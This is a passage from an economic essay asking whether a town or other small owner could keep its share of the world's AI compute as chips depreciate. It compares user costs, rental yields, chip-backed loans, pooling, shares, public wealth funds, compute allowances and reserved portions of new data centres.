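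The most serious limit is that rivals benefit from the same algorithmic progress. If each unit of compute does *a* units of useful work, an owner with *K* units does *aK*, and the whole world, with *T* units, does *aT*. Better algorithms raise *a*, but the owner's share of the work is *aK/aT*, which is still *K/T*. Algorithmic progress can therefore make the town's clinic run better every year without slowing the decline in the town's share.

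In practice, the owner's share of useful work falls faster than *K/T*. Frontier companies use their best models months before comparable weights are public, and they run them on chips with more memory and faster links. The frontier is also advancing faster than it used to. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

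### Which purposes last ten years

If the town never buys another chip, 90 of its 100 H100s will still work after ten years at a failure rate of 1% a year, or 39 at 9% a year. The H100 will then be 13 years past its launch, so the town will probably have to maintain some of the software itself. Ten years of service is not unusual for a public owner. Léobet and colleagues report that the French supercomputer centre uses its GPUs heavily for five or six years and then for lighter jobs, and that it assumes a total life of ten years in its carbon accounts.

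Thirty-nine H100s can still provide a chatbot for a town of 20,000 people. In Cao and colleagues' tests, eight H100s handled about 5,300 tokens a second in chatbot conversations with the larger Llama. Four such groups could give each resident about 90,000 tokens a day. A long conversation uses a few thousand, so there would be plenty even if most people used the chatbot at the same hours. Agents that work on a task for hours use far more, so the town could run them for only some residents.

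| Purpose | What it needs | After ten years without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Private assistant for writing, translation and advice | Fixed capacity | Probably survives |
| Clinic records, tutoring, local-language services | Fixed capacity | Probably survives |
| Fallback if suppliers withdraw or raise prices | Fixed capacity | Survives in a basic form |
| Assistant that negotiates against other people's AI | Mostly a share | Probably fails |
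| Cyber defence | A share, except for routine work | Mostly fails |
| Matching a rival's research | A share | Fails within a few years |
| Bargaining weight like that of a strike | A share | Fails within a few years |

Ageing chips can still serve the purposes at the top of the table because those jobs stay about the same size. A clinic with the same number of patients has about as many records to summarise in 2035 as in 2025, and a better model can summarise them with less computation. Mozilla gives examples that need very little hardware, such as a model that runs on a phone and diagnoses disease in cassava plants for East African farmers who have no signal.

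People may come to expect more, though. An assistant that seemed capable in 2026 could seem crude in 2035, when others have assistants that do a month's work unsupervised. The gap matters little for translation or help with homework, but a great deal when a resident's assistant disputes an insurance claim with the insurer's assistant, because the better system may win however good the other one is.

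Chips that still provide a fixed capacity might also not be worth the electricity they use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and servers, 39 H100s cost about $48,000 a year to power. If price-performance keeps rising 49% a year, new chips with the full capacity of the original 100 would cost about $37,000 in 2035, less than a year's electricity for the 39 old ones. A town that only wants to keep its capacity would therefore be foolish to go ten years without renewal, even though it could.

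Cyber defence combines both kinds of need. Installing updates and checking the town's own systems takes modest, fairly steady capacity. Finding weaknesses before attackers do is a race, and open-weight models are further behind there. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best of them trail the closed frontier by six to seven months. They are still good enough to be dangerous. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before the fixes reached users. It broke into six versions for about $1,000 each, though the same approach failed against Chrome. An attacker can rent new chips for such work, so a defender with a fixed number of old ones falls further behind each year.

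Research can also be useful without being competitive. A university with old H100s can keep studying small models or analysing its own data for years, but it cannot keep up with a company whose compute triples or quadruples every year, because that company can run many more experiments and use the results to improve its next model.

An ageing stock of chips is most certain to lose its bargaining weight, because that depends entirely on the owner's share of the world's stock. Even if the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, a 1% share would fall to about 0.016% in ten years. The owner can still walk away from a supplier. A citizen with a working assistant of their own can refuse a supplier's worst terms, and a town can keep its clinic running if a company or government cuts off its access. This gives them some protection from being shut out, but the supplier loses almost nothing when they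 leave.

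## Whether owners could pay for replacements

The town can slow the loss of its share only by buying more chips, and the obvious source of money is the rent on the chips it already has. Since 2023 rents have been high enough to pay several times over for replacing an old chip with one of equal capacity, but too low for the town to keep pace with a world stock that roughly triples every year.

### What a year of ownership costs

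Economists call the cost of owning a machine for a year its user cost. Suppose an investor buys a machine at price P, rents it out for a year and then sells it. A new investor would pay P′ for the machine if it still works, but there is a chance δ that it has failed. If the investor could have earned interest at rate r by lending the money instead, the rent R, after running costs, has to be at least

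R = rP + δP′ + (P − P′)

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, derives the formula by finding the rent that would leave an investor no better or worse off than a lender. In the formula, rP is the forgone interest, and δP′ is wear, the value lost when machines fail. P − P′ is the fall in price of a machine that still works, which for chips is mostly due to obsolescence.

If an H100 costs $20,000, annual interest is 8%, wear is 1% and the price falls by a third each year, in line with Epoch AI's trend, then the owner forgoes $1,600 in interest in the first year and loses about $130 to wear and $6,600 to the fall in price. To cover this, the chip must earn roughly $8,300 after running costs, or 42% of its price. Nearly four-fifths of that only makes up for obsolescence. Excluding interest, the owner has to spend 34% of the holding's value each year to maintain its money value.

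Competition should push rents towards user cost, because investors build more data centres when rents are above it and fewer when they are below. If an owner earns exactly the user cost and reinvests all of it, the value of the holding grows at the interest rate, 8% a year. A dollar also buys 49% more performance than a year earlier, so the owner's capacity grows by a factor of 1.08 × 1.49, or about 1.6, each year. If the world's stock grows faster than that, the owner's share falls even though all the income is reinvested.

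### Albrecht's case against ever-growing capital

Albrecht used the formula to dispute a forecast by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they predict that once machines can do all work, capital will keep accumulating and its owners will receive nearly all income. Albrecht replied that people stop adding machines when the next one earns less than its depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. For cutting-edge AI hardware, he suggested that physical decay might take 5% a year and obsolescence another 20 to 30%, and he considered a total of 30% plausible. With 3% for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33% a year.

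The return on capital would have to stay above that threshold forever, however large the capital stock grew. If it ever fell below, accumulation would stop. Capital's share of income might by then be 70 or 80%, but workers would keep the rest. Albrecht sees a tension in the forecast, because the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes last year's machines obsolete.

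Trammell and Patel had already allowed for faster depreciation, citing a figure of 30% a year for GPUs. They argued that this would make capital harder to tax, since an investor whose machines soon need replacing can put the replacements in another country. Their figure comes from the study of the Titan supercomputer, but Titan's failure records don't support a rate of wear that high. Albrecht's version, in which most of the loss in value comes from obsolescence, fits the evidence better.

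In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered that Albrecht had missed the point. The scenario assumes that machines have completely replaced labour, so Mowshowitz saw little sense in asking how easily capital substitutes for labour or whether depreciation limits capital's share. His objection is fair for the end state, but Albrecht was also writing about the decades before it, when workers would still earn something.

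A stronger objection is that obsolescence and wear affect an economy differently. A chip that has lost a third of its price still does as much work as before, and its replacement costs a third less. The 33% bar applies to a price that falls every year, so a given amount of compute has to earn fewer dollars each year to meet it. Albrecht's baseline model excludes this effect because it assumes that a dollar of saving always buys the same amount of capital. The world's stock of compute has more than tripled each year since 2022, while chips were losing about a third of their value annually. High depreciation is therefore a weak reason to expect the stock to stop growing, but it is a serious cost for anyone who owns part of it.

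### An H100 server from purchase to replacement

Suppose the town had bought a server with eight H100s in the middle of 2023. Epoch AI puts the price of a card at $30,000 that year, so the eight cards would have cost $240,000. Suppose also that the rest of the server and its network connections cost another $60,000.

The town rents the server out on a series of one-year contracts, each priced at the middle of the range SemiAnalysis reported around that time. Customers pay for 85% of the hours, which allows for faults and gaps between contracts. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs $10,000 a year. Data-centre space costs an assumed $18,000, and repairs and staff $15,000.

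Using advertised prices would overstate owners' ability to pay for replacements. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, 29% more than customers of smaller AI clouds were paying.

| Year starting in July | Rent per chip-hour | Income after running costs | Cost of the same capacity, new | Income as a share of that cost | Yearly growth in the world's stock that the owner could match |
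|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.98 | $134,000 | $300,000 | 45% | 1.7-fold |
| 2024 | $2.30 | $94,000 | $201,000 | 47% | 1.7-fold |
| 2025 | $1.83 | $66,000 | $135,000 | 49% | 1.7-fold |
| 2026 | $2.40 | $100,000 | $91,000 | 110% | 2.6-fold |

The fourth column assumes that the cost of a whole server falls by a third a year, although Epoch AI's trend covers only the cards. The last column is the yield in the fifth column multiplied by 1.49 (the gain in what a dollar buys), plus the 99% of the old capacity that survives.

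In each of the first three years, the yield was slightly above the 42% that the user-cost formula predicts. It exceeded the 34% needed to preserve the holding's money value, but was only about a third of the 135% needed to preserve its share of the world's stock when that stock triples.

The fourth year looks much better because of the 2026 shortage, but its figures are partly a guess. They assume that rent stays at its April 2026 level until mid-2027 and that new chips kept getting cheaper in 2026. If the price of performance instead stayed at its end-of-2025 level, the yield would be about 95%, and the owner could match 2.4-fold growth, while the world's stock was growing about 2.7-fold.

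Suppose the town saved all the income from the first three years in a replacement reserve. By mid-2026 it would have had $294,000, almost exactly what the server cost. At the prices in the table, that would buy 3.2 times the original capacity, and with the old server still running the town would have 4.2 times as much as in 2023. The world's stock grew about 36-fold in the same period, so the town would have kept 12% of its original share, compared with less than 3% if it had saved nothing. Buying new chips every year would have raised the 12% to only about 13%.

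Money put into a reserve also can't be spent on anything else. If the town's $2 million grant yields 45% a year, the town has to set aside about $670,000 of the $900,000 income to preserve the grant's money value, which leaves about $11 a year for each of 20,000 residents. If the clinic and schools use the chips for free, there is no rent, and taxpayers have to put about $34 each into the reserve every year.

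Newer machines can earn far more, at least on paper. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to put into operation, including its share of the building, and about $200,000 a year to run. Large cloud providers quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack. At those prices, a fully rented rack would earn at least 142% of its upfront cost in a year after running costs, enough for its owner to keep the same share of the world's compute even while the total tripled.

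Few small owners could count on that. Nvidia put cloud rates for its B200 chip at about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour in August 2026. A 72-GPU rack that earned those rates 85% of the time would yield 59 to 80%. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a rate of $9.52 for late November. That rate would raise the yield to 109%, still slightly too little to match 2.7-fold growth, and long contracts pay much less.

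High yields and fast growth also tend to occur together. A rack that pays for itself in a year attracts investors, who order more racks and so dilute everyone else's share. An owner therefore can't expect 2026 yields if the stock grows slowly. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy think quick payback answers many of the worries about short chip lives, but they expect frequent replacement to leave owners with less cash to pay out, even while revenue grows fast.

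### What large owners pay

The 2023 server had an ordinary price, but hyperscalers can get more for their money, especially when they design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, Nvidia's best at the time, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivered about 1.9 times.

Part of this gap arises because Epoch AI prices the in-house chips near their procurement cost, which includes neither a margin as large as Nvidia's nor what Google and Amazon spend on design. The figures therefore don't compare the chips' engineering well, but they help show who can afford renewal. Google avoids Nvidia's margin and can spread its design costs over a huge number of chips, while a town can't do either. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outsiders, but those buyers will presumably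 pay a margin too.

Large buyers may also get discounts on the same chip. Epoch AI notes that prices vary with the customer, the volume and the timing, but its data do not show how large the discounts are. The next table applies invented discounts, and one based on Google's advantage, to the first year of the 2023 server.

| What the buyer pays | Cost of the server | Yield in the first year | Growth in the world's stock that the owner could match |
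|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more than in the example | $360,000 | 37% | 1.5-fold |
| The price in the example | $300,000 | 45% | 1.7-fold |
| 20% less | $240,000 | 56% | 1.8-fold |
| 40% of the normal price for the cards, as Google might | $156,000 | 86% | 2.3-fold |

Even a buyer with Google's advantage could not have kept its share of compute by spending only the rent its hardware earned. The hyperscalers have increased their shares by also spending profits from other businesses and, increasingly, borrowed money. A town that wants to keep up would also need outside money.

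Delivery dates matter as well as prices. SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster of chips in spring 2026 to buying drugs. A buyer who places one small order has little to offer a supplier that can sell everything to its largest customers. Suppliers don't publish their queues, so it is hard to say how much longer small buyers wait. If a delivery comes six months late, the town loses about half a year's income, or 22% of the chips' price at the 2023 yield. If the world's stock is tripling each year, the late chips will also add only 58% as much to the town's share as they would have on time.

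The newest systems are also hard to buy in small amounts. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the $4.5 million to the rack and the rest to land, buildings, electrical systems, liquid cooling and other infrastructure. A town with a room built for air-cooled H100s would have to pay for much of that infrastructure before it could run a new rack. It could buy an eight-chip server instead, but Cao and colleagues put the price of one with B200s at $600,000, two-thirds of the town's yearly income from its chips.

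If the town replaces only the cards that fail, used H100s might be the best choice because they fit its existing servers. They sold for $18,500 each in March 2026, while the same peak performance in a GB300 cost about $11,000. Used H100s can still cost less to get running because the town doesn't need to buy new servers for them.

### Borrowing against chips

An owner who can't pay for new chips out of income can borrow. In a chip-backed loan, the lender may seize the chips if the borrower stops paying, and it usually wants a claim on the customers' payments too. In July 2025, CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan of this kind to pay for equipment that would serve OpenAI. The interest rate was four percentage points above the benchmark overnight rate, or a little over 8% at the time.

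Under a lease, a finance company buys the chips and the user pays a fixed rent for a few years, then returns them. The finance company bears the risk that the chips will be worth little by then, and charges for it. Leasing would make it easy for a town to move to new chips every few years. But the finance company would own them, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to spread ownership.

Both kinds of deal depend on what the chips will be worth at the end. Suppose the town had borrowed $240,000 of the $300,000 for its 2023 server at 8%. Equal yearly payments over four years would be about $72,000, which is more than the server earned in its third year. Over eight years they would be only $42,000, which the town could have met easily. After four years, however, it would still owe $138,000, while the same capacity in new chips would cost about $61,000 if prices kept to the trend. A lender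 that seized the server then could lose more than half of what it was owed.

Chip makers can cover part of this risk with a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay the lender if the chips end up worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The announcement gave no interest rates, and the final agreements were still to come. Gillespie (2026) reported that the deals would use compute as collateral for new debt, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said none of the six firms he approached had turned him down.

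Nvidia offered to support the residual value in some deals, for up to 25% of the total. For the town's server, a 25% guarantee would cover $75,000, almost all of the gap after four years. Nvidia had previously gone further for some customers. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) described it as having used its own balance sheet to back OpenAI and others, and took the new plan as a sign that even Nvidia could finance only so much of the boom alone.

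Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report from October, found bankers and fund managers unconvinced that chips could serve as long-term collateral. Three banking sources outside the original group said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or the borrower might need a customer with a strong credit rating whose payments would cover the debt. They did not think the market was ready to treat chips like aircraft, which airlines routinely lease and borrow against. Another source expected strong guarantees and contracts to back tens of billions of dollars of loans then being prepared.

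The disagreement is mainly about how long chips earn money. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk* reported Huang's claim in October that the chips carried the lowest risk of any asset. *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026) reported that Huang gave them a productive life of seven to eight years, while most lenders assumed four. The A100's record supports Huang on how long a chip stays in use. But lenders also need to know what a chip will earn in its seventh year, and the low rents on long contracts suggest that the market expects rents to fall well below today's.

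Debt can help an owner grow, but not by enough to maintain its share. A town that bought a 2023 server entirely with its own money would have earned 11% on that money in the first year. If it had borrowed 80% of the price at 8%, it would have earned 23% on its smaller stake. By keeping the same proportion of debt and reinvesting everything, it could have matched growth of about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold without debt. The larger gain comes only once, at the start, when borrowing lets the town buy five times as many chips with the same amount of its own money.

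Borrowing also magnifies losses. The price of performance roughly halved each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a year like that, with the same rent, the town would lose about 6% of its money without a loan and about 60% with one. A city could probably borrow more cheaply by pledging its taxes instead of its chips, but then the residents would bear the loss.

A slump would hit many borrowers at once. Some critics already worry about suppliers that finance their own customers, and about circular deals, in which money that a supplier invests in a customer comes back as orders. Morningstar analysts cited by Gulf Times noted that both played a part in the dot-com boom and bust. If rents fell sharply, chips would lose value as collateral just as lenders became more cautious. Towns that had borrowed heavily could lose their chips to lenders, who would probably sell them to whichever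 large company still had cash. Towns without debts could buy chips cheaply if they had kept a cash reserve.

BCLP (2026), a law firm that advises on such loans, says a deal should settle, among other things, who bears the "refresh risk", the risk attached to replacing ageing hardware, and what remains valuable once the first generation of chips has gone. A power connection, a building with liquid cooling and a base of paying customers can all outlast several generations of chips. A public scheme that owned those as well as the chips would have better collateral to offer, and would still own something of value once the chips were worthless.

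### Pooling among small owners

At a 45% yield, a town with 100 chips worth $2 million earns $900,000 a year, so it would need five years of that income to put a single $4.5 million rack into operation. Ten such towns buying together could afford two racks every year. They would also avoid the risk of spending five years' savings just before a better chip comes out.

A pool can hire people to maintain old software and keep a shared stock of spare parts. By buying several models of chip, it can limit the damage from a manufacturing defect like the one that disabled many of Titan's GPUs. It can also offer lenders a larger and steadier income, and losing one customer is less likely to stop the payments.

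Trammell and Patel see pooling as one way to slow the growth of inequality, because large investors earn higher returns than small ones. They cite Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments got the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. They suggest helping small investors pool their money to get the same returns, for instance by giving some banks more freedom in how they invest deposits. This would mean stronger public deposit insurance, which is an implicit subsidy. With chips, large owners would keep part of their advantage over even a very big pool, unless the pool could also design chips or buy them near the cost of making them.

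They also point out that if large holdings earn more per dollar, the most efficient arrangement is for everyone to hand their capital to a few managers in exchange for a share of the returns. Every step that makes a pool cheaper to run, such as using a single site, operator or supplier, also makes it easier for one person to control all the chips. That may not matter to an owner who wants income. But if the grant is meant to stop anyone from controlling too much compute, each saving has to be weighed against the added concentration.

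Pooling does not slow the growth of everyone else's stock. If 100 towns pooled chips worth $200 million that earned 45% of their value in a year, the towns would earn about $90 million. To hold their combined share while the world's stock grew 2.7-fold, they would have to spend about $230 million on new chips, so they would need another $140 million from taxes or new grants. With a 20% discount, they would still be about $94 million short. The shortfall would be larger the next year, because the pool would have more chips and would have to keep pace with a larger world stock.

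That shortfall would disappear if growth in the world's stock of AI chips slowed enough. If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level while price-performance kept improving, the stock would be growing only about 1.6-fold a year by 2029. A pool that still earned 45% could then hold its share by reinvesting nearly all its rent, which would leave almost nothing to pay its members. But the pool would have to survive until then, and the oversupply that ends a building boom might also lower rents.

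## Choosing a form of ownership that gets renewed

Rent alone would not have let a group of towns keep pace with growth in the world's stock of chips in any year since 2023, so someone else has to pay for part of the renewal, and who pays depends on what the towns own. They could own chips outright, or on condition that part of the rent goes into a replacement reserve. They could also hold shares in a company or public fund that keeps buying chips, receive a yearly allowance of computing time, or have a legal right to a fixed portion of every new data centre.

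### The same 1% in each form

Suppose a group of owners has 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2026, or about 530,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $5.8 billion at the end-of-2025 price of Nvidia's GB300. The world's stock then doubles every year, more slowly than it grew in 2026, and is 32 times as large by the end of 2031. The table also gives results for a case where spending on chips stays at its 2026 level and the stock grows 13-fold. In both cases, 1% of chips fail each year and a dollar buys 49% more performance each year. A chip earns 45% of its replacement cost after running costs, as the town's H100 server did in its first year. The results are original calculations.

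| Form of ownership | Who pays for renewal | Share after five years, stock growing 32-fold | Share after five years, stock growing 13-fold | Can the holder stop the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned outright | Nobody | 0.03% | 0.07% | Yes, if the holder houses them |
| Chips with a reserve that preserves their money value | The holder, from part of the rent | 0.23% | 0.56% | Yes, if the holder houses them |
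| Chips with a reserve that takes all the rent | The holder, who gets no income | 0.39% | 0.97% | Yes, if the holder houses them |
| Shares in a company that rents out chips and sells new stock to grow | The company and new investors | 0.39% | 0.97% | No, the holder can only vote |
| Shares in a company that keeps its share of compute using other profits | The company | 1% | 1% | No, the holder can only vote |
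| Allowance of a fixed number of chip-hours a year | The supplier or the state | 0.03% | 0.08% | No |
| Allowance worth a fixed sum of money a year | The supplier or the state | 0.23% | 0.56% | No |
| Allowance of a fixed percentage of all compute | The supplier or the state | 1% | 1% | No |
| Fixed portion of every new data centre | The builder and its customers | 1% | 1% | Only if the holder owns actual racks |

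The rows that depend on rent are sensitive to the 45% yield. At 68%, owners could keep up with a stock of compute that doubles every year without outside money, and yields in 2026 were even higher. But those yields came from a shortage, so a scheme that relied on them would be badly designed because it would need the shortage to be permanent.

### Owning the chips

A town that owns its chips outright, along with the room they are in, needs little from anyone after delivery except electricity and spare parts. If the chips are in someone else's data centre, the town may be able to switch them off, but so can the operator. Being able to switch them off is enough for a strike, but a clinic that wants a fallback needs to be able to keep them running.

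Chips owned outright can secure a fixed capacity, but they are a very poor way to hold a share.

A compulsory reserve works like the fund that flat owners pay into for a new roof. A trustee takes a set part of the rent before the owners receive anything, and may spend it only on chips. Preserving the holding's money value takes about three-quarters of the rent. If the trustee takes all the rent, the owners keep more of their share but receive no income from their chips for five years.

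The reserve is attractive because it doesn't rely on anyone's generosity, and each replacement comes under the owners' control. But the right rate of saving changes a lot from year to year. When price-performance was improving by 6% a year, saving 7% of the holding's value would have been enough to preserve it. When price-performance was doubling, the trustee would have needed to save about 50%, more than the chips earned. A trustee saving at a fixed rate would have to build up a surplus in slow periods, when the owners would be most tempted to call it wasteful.

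### Shares, new stock and pre-emption rights

A share in a company is a claim on whatever the company owns, including chips it buys later. A shareholder's indirect share of the world's compute is their share of the company multiplied by the company's share of the world's compute. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a 4% stake in its parent company, Alphabet, was an indirect claim on about 1% of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, so a stake in either was mostly a claim on profits made with chips that other companies owned.

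As long as Alphabet keeps its quarter of the compute, the holder of that 4% stake in Alphabet keeps 1% of the compute without doing anything. Alphabet can pay for new chips out of its advertising profits, which no town can do. If it borrows instead, its lenders have first claim on what the chips earn.

Suppose a company only owns chips and rents them out, so it has no other business to fund its growth. To double its capacity in a year, it must spend 68% of the value of its fleet. It earns 45% of that value, so it sells new shares to raise the remaining 23%. If investors value the company at what its chips would cost to replace, the new shareholders end up with 17% of it, and each existing stake shrinks by 17%. After five years at this rate, an indirect share of 1% has fallen to 0.39%.

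A reserve that took all the rent would have left the original owners with the same fraction, because in both cases they have put in their rent and nothing more. Shares are better than a reserve only if the company has some advantage that the owners lack, such as other profits, cheaper chips or a high share price. If investors valued the company at three times the cost of its chips, it could raise the same money by issuing far fewer shares, and the original 1% would fall only to 0.75%.

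A pre-emption right lets existing shareholders buy new shares before outsiders can, in proportion to what they already hold. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares drops from 10% to 8% if the company sells 25 new ones to other people. With a pre-emption right, that person can buy 2.5 of the 25 and stay at 10%.

The right protects only holders who can pay for the new shares. The owners of the 1% would have to pay about $1.3 billion in the first year and $13 billion over five years to buy their part of every issue at the value of the chips, and they would receive no income in the meantime. A holder without cash can sometimes sell the right, which has value whenever the new shares are priced below the market, but the holder's stake still shrinks.

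British law gives shareholders pre-emption rights by default when a company issues shares for cash, though they can vote to waive them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders have these rights only if the company's charter grants them. Pre-emption rights also usually exclude shares issued to staff. A public scheme that relied on shares would need to negotiate these rights, extend them to staff shares and set money aside to use them.

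### Bostrom's widely held company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the fullest case for spreading control of AI through shares. It proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including in countries that are rivals of the host country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. States, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

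Much of his argument is practical. Courts already enforce company law and property rights, whereas a new international body could take years to set up. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 is complete inequality. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score 0.96, because Americans are about 4% of the world's people. The comparison is useful because it shows that a public project can exclude most people. But both scores are close to complete inequality, and they are a poor guide to who would control the company. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries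 1,000. He acknowledges that three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

Shareholders' claim on compute is renewed for as long as the companies keep buying or renting it. But if the companies raise the money by selling stock, shareholders who can't afford their part of each issue lose the most. A fund that bought shares for poor countries in one round would have to keep buying in later rounds to preserve its stake.

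### Public wealth funds

A government can give itself stronger protection than a pre-emption right. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to give half their equity to a public fund. The bill's definition covers data centres and computing equipment as well as models, so the fund would hold claims on chips, not only on the companies that rent them.

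The companies would have to pay in newly created shares. A company with 100 shares would need to create 100 more for the Treasury, as American Action Forum's critique of the bill, *An End to AI Competition?*, points out. The bill also taxes every later issue, including shares for staff, although Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes the tax as a one-time transfer. If the company, now with 200 shares, sold 25 to new investors, it would owe the fund another 25, so the fund would keep its 50% stake permanently without paying anything.

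Private shareholders would bear that cost. Selling those 25 shares would cut the original shareholders' stake from 50% to 40%, compared with 44% without the later tax. The tax would therefore nearly double the stake they give up to raise money from investors, which would push companies to borrow more or buy fewer chips. The fund's half of the company would be secure, but the company might grow more slowly than its foreign rivals.

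The planned payouts could slow renewal as well. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for each American. The fund could not make payouts that forced it to sell shares, so most of the cash would presumably have to come from dividends. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so if the fund owned half of each company, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. For comparison, the world spent only a little over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Until the companies were much more profitable, the fund would struggle to pay each American $1,000 while letting its companies keep buying chips at full speed.

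Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, is the usual model for such payments. It paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and Fortune (2026) puts the 2026 payment at $1,200. People who relied on a public AI fund for their living would need steadier payments.

Voluntary schemes are smaller and offer less protection. OpenAI has discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the American government, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. If a company issued enough new shares each year to make up a tenth of its new total, a 5% stake with no protection against dilution would fall below 3% in five years. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making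 a profit.

Even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help a company grow. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. A citizen who fears that companies and the state will combine against the public may consider such a stake worse than none.

The Sanders bill also raises this worry, because one commission of seven people would vote half the shares of every large AI company in America. The bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party, requires the commission to publish its votes, and bars it from using them to coordinate competitors. American Action Forum reasonably doubts that anyone could enforce the last rule when the commission's representatives on every board would have the same official goals. A fund can spread income very widely and still leave control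 of the machines with a few people.

### Allowances and Zuckerberg's manifesto

The holder of a recurring allowance receives computing time each year and owns no equipment. This suits people who want to use AI but have nowhere to put a chip. The supplier replaces old machines, pays the engineers and bears the risk of buying new ones at the wrong time.

How well a promise of future compute keeps its value depends on the unit it is stated in. A promise of a fixed number of H100-hours a year loses value almost as quickly as a gift of H100s. A fixed sum of money does better if rents fall as fast as chip prices, as the table assumes. But H100 rents fell by only about 8% a year between early 2023 and April 2026. If that continued, the money would buy 0.05% of the world's compute after five years, not 0.23%. Only a percentage of total compute keeps its value as the total grows, and even that needs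 a rule about quality, because a supplier could otherwise meet its obligation with old chips at hours when demand is low.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a looser promise in the company's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He argues that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is safest when everybody has it, because people with competing interests then check one another. Meta would give billions of people a free version and auction compute to those who wanted more. He expects the auction to keep prices low and direct capacity to whatever people find most valuable.

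An auction measures value by what people can pay, so a town bidding against a large company during a shortage would probably lose. Zuckerberg also wants the AI companies and clouds together to commit the "significant majority" of their compute to people's own goals. Because this commitment is a share, the amount of compute promised would grow with the total. But the companies would decide what counted as people's own goals, and nobody outside them could enforce the promise.

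Zuckerberg raises a difficulty for every form in the table. If a self-improving AI system got 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, it could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. Holders of 1% of the hardware would then have much less than 1% of the total intelligence, unless they also got the improved software.

### A portion of every new data centre

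Goodman (2026), a law professor, replied in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that spreading AI widely means little if a few companies own the compute and choose who gets it. Among other remedies, Goodman suggested that hyperscalers set aside "civic compute credits" whenever they build a data centre, much as a developer might have to provide a public park. Charities, local governments and schools would use the credits as they saw fit. The precedent is American cable television, where companies building networks had to reserve channels for public, educational and government use.

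Goodman leaves the amount open, but a fixed percentage of all new compute would work well against dilution because it adjusts to unpredictable growth better than any other form. Receiving 1% of all new compute is enough to maintain a 1% share. If construction stopped, owners would receive no new portions, but their old ones wouldn't be diluted either.

The law should cover all new chips, not just those in new data centres, because companies also put new chips into old buildings. If a quarter of new compute went into existing sites, a 1% share would fall to 0.76% in five years under a rule that covered only new data centres. A law that applied only in the United States would have to reserve about 1.4% of new compute there to match 1% of the world's total.

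The builder pays for the reserved machines at first, and its customers probably pay for them later. Reserving 1% of a data centre raises the cost of each remaining unit by about 1%, which few customers would notice. Reserving 10% raises it by 11%, enough to drive some projects to another country. Someone also has to pay for the electricity that the reserved machines use, and a town that received free chips but had to pay for their power might leave them idle.

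Credits would give the holder no more control than any other allowance. Similarly, a city with a reserved cable channel could choose its programmes, but the cable company still ran the wires. To give outside owners power over the machines, the law would have to transfer title to particular racks, with separate locks and switches. The owners could then shut down their racks, but they could not keep them running if the operator cut the power.

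### Why control and renewal pull apart

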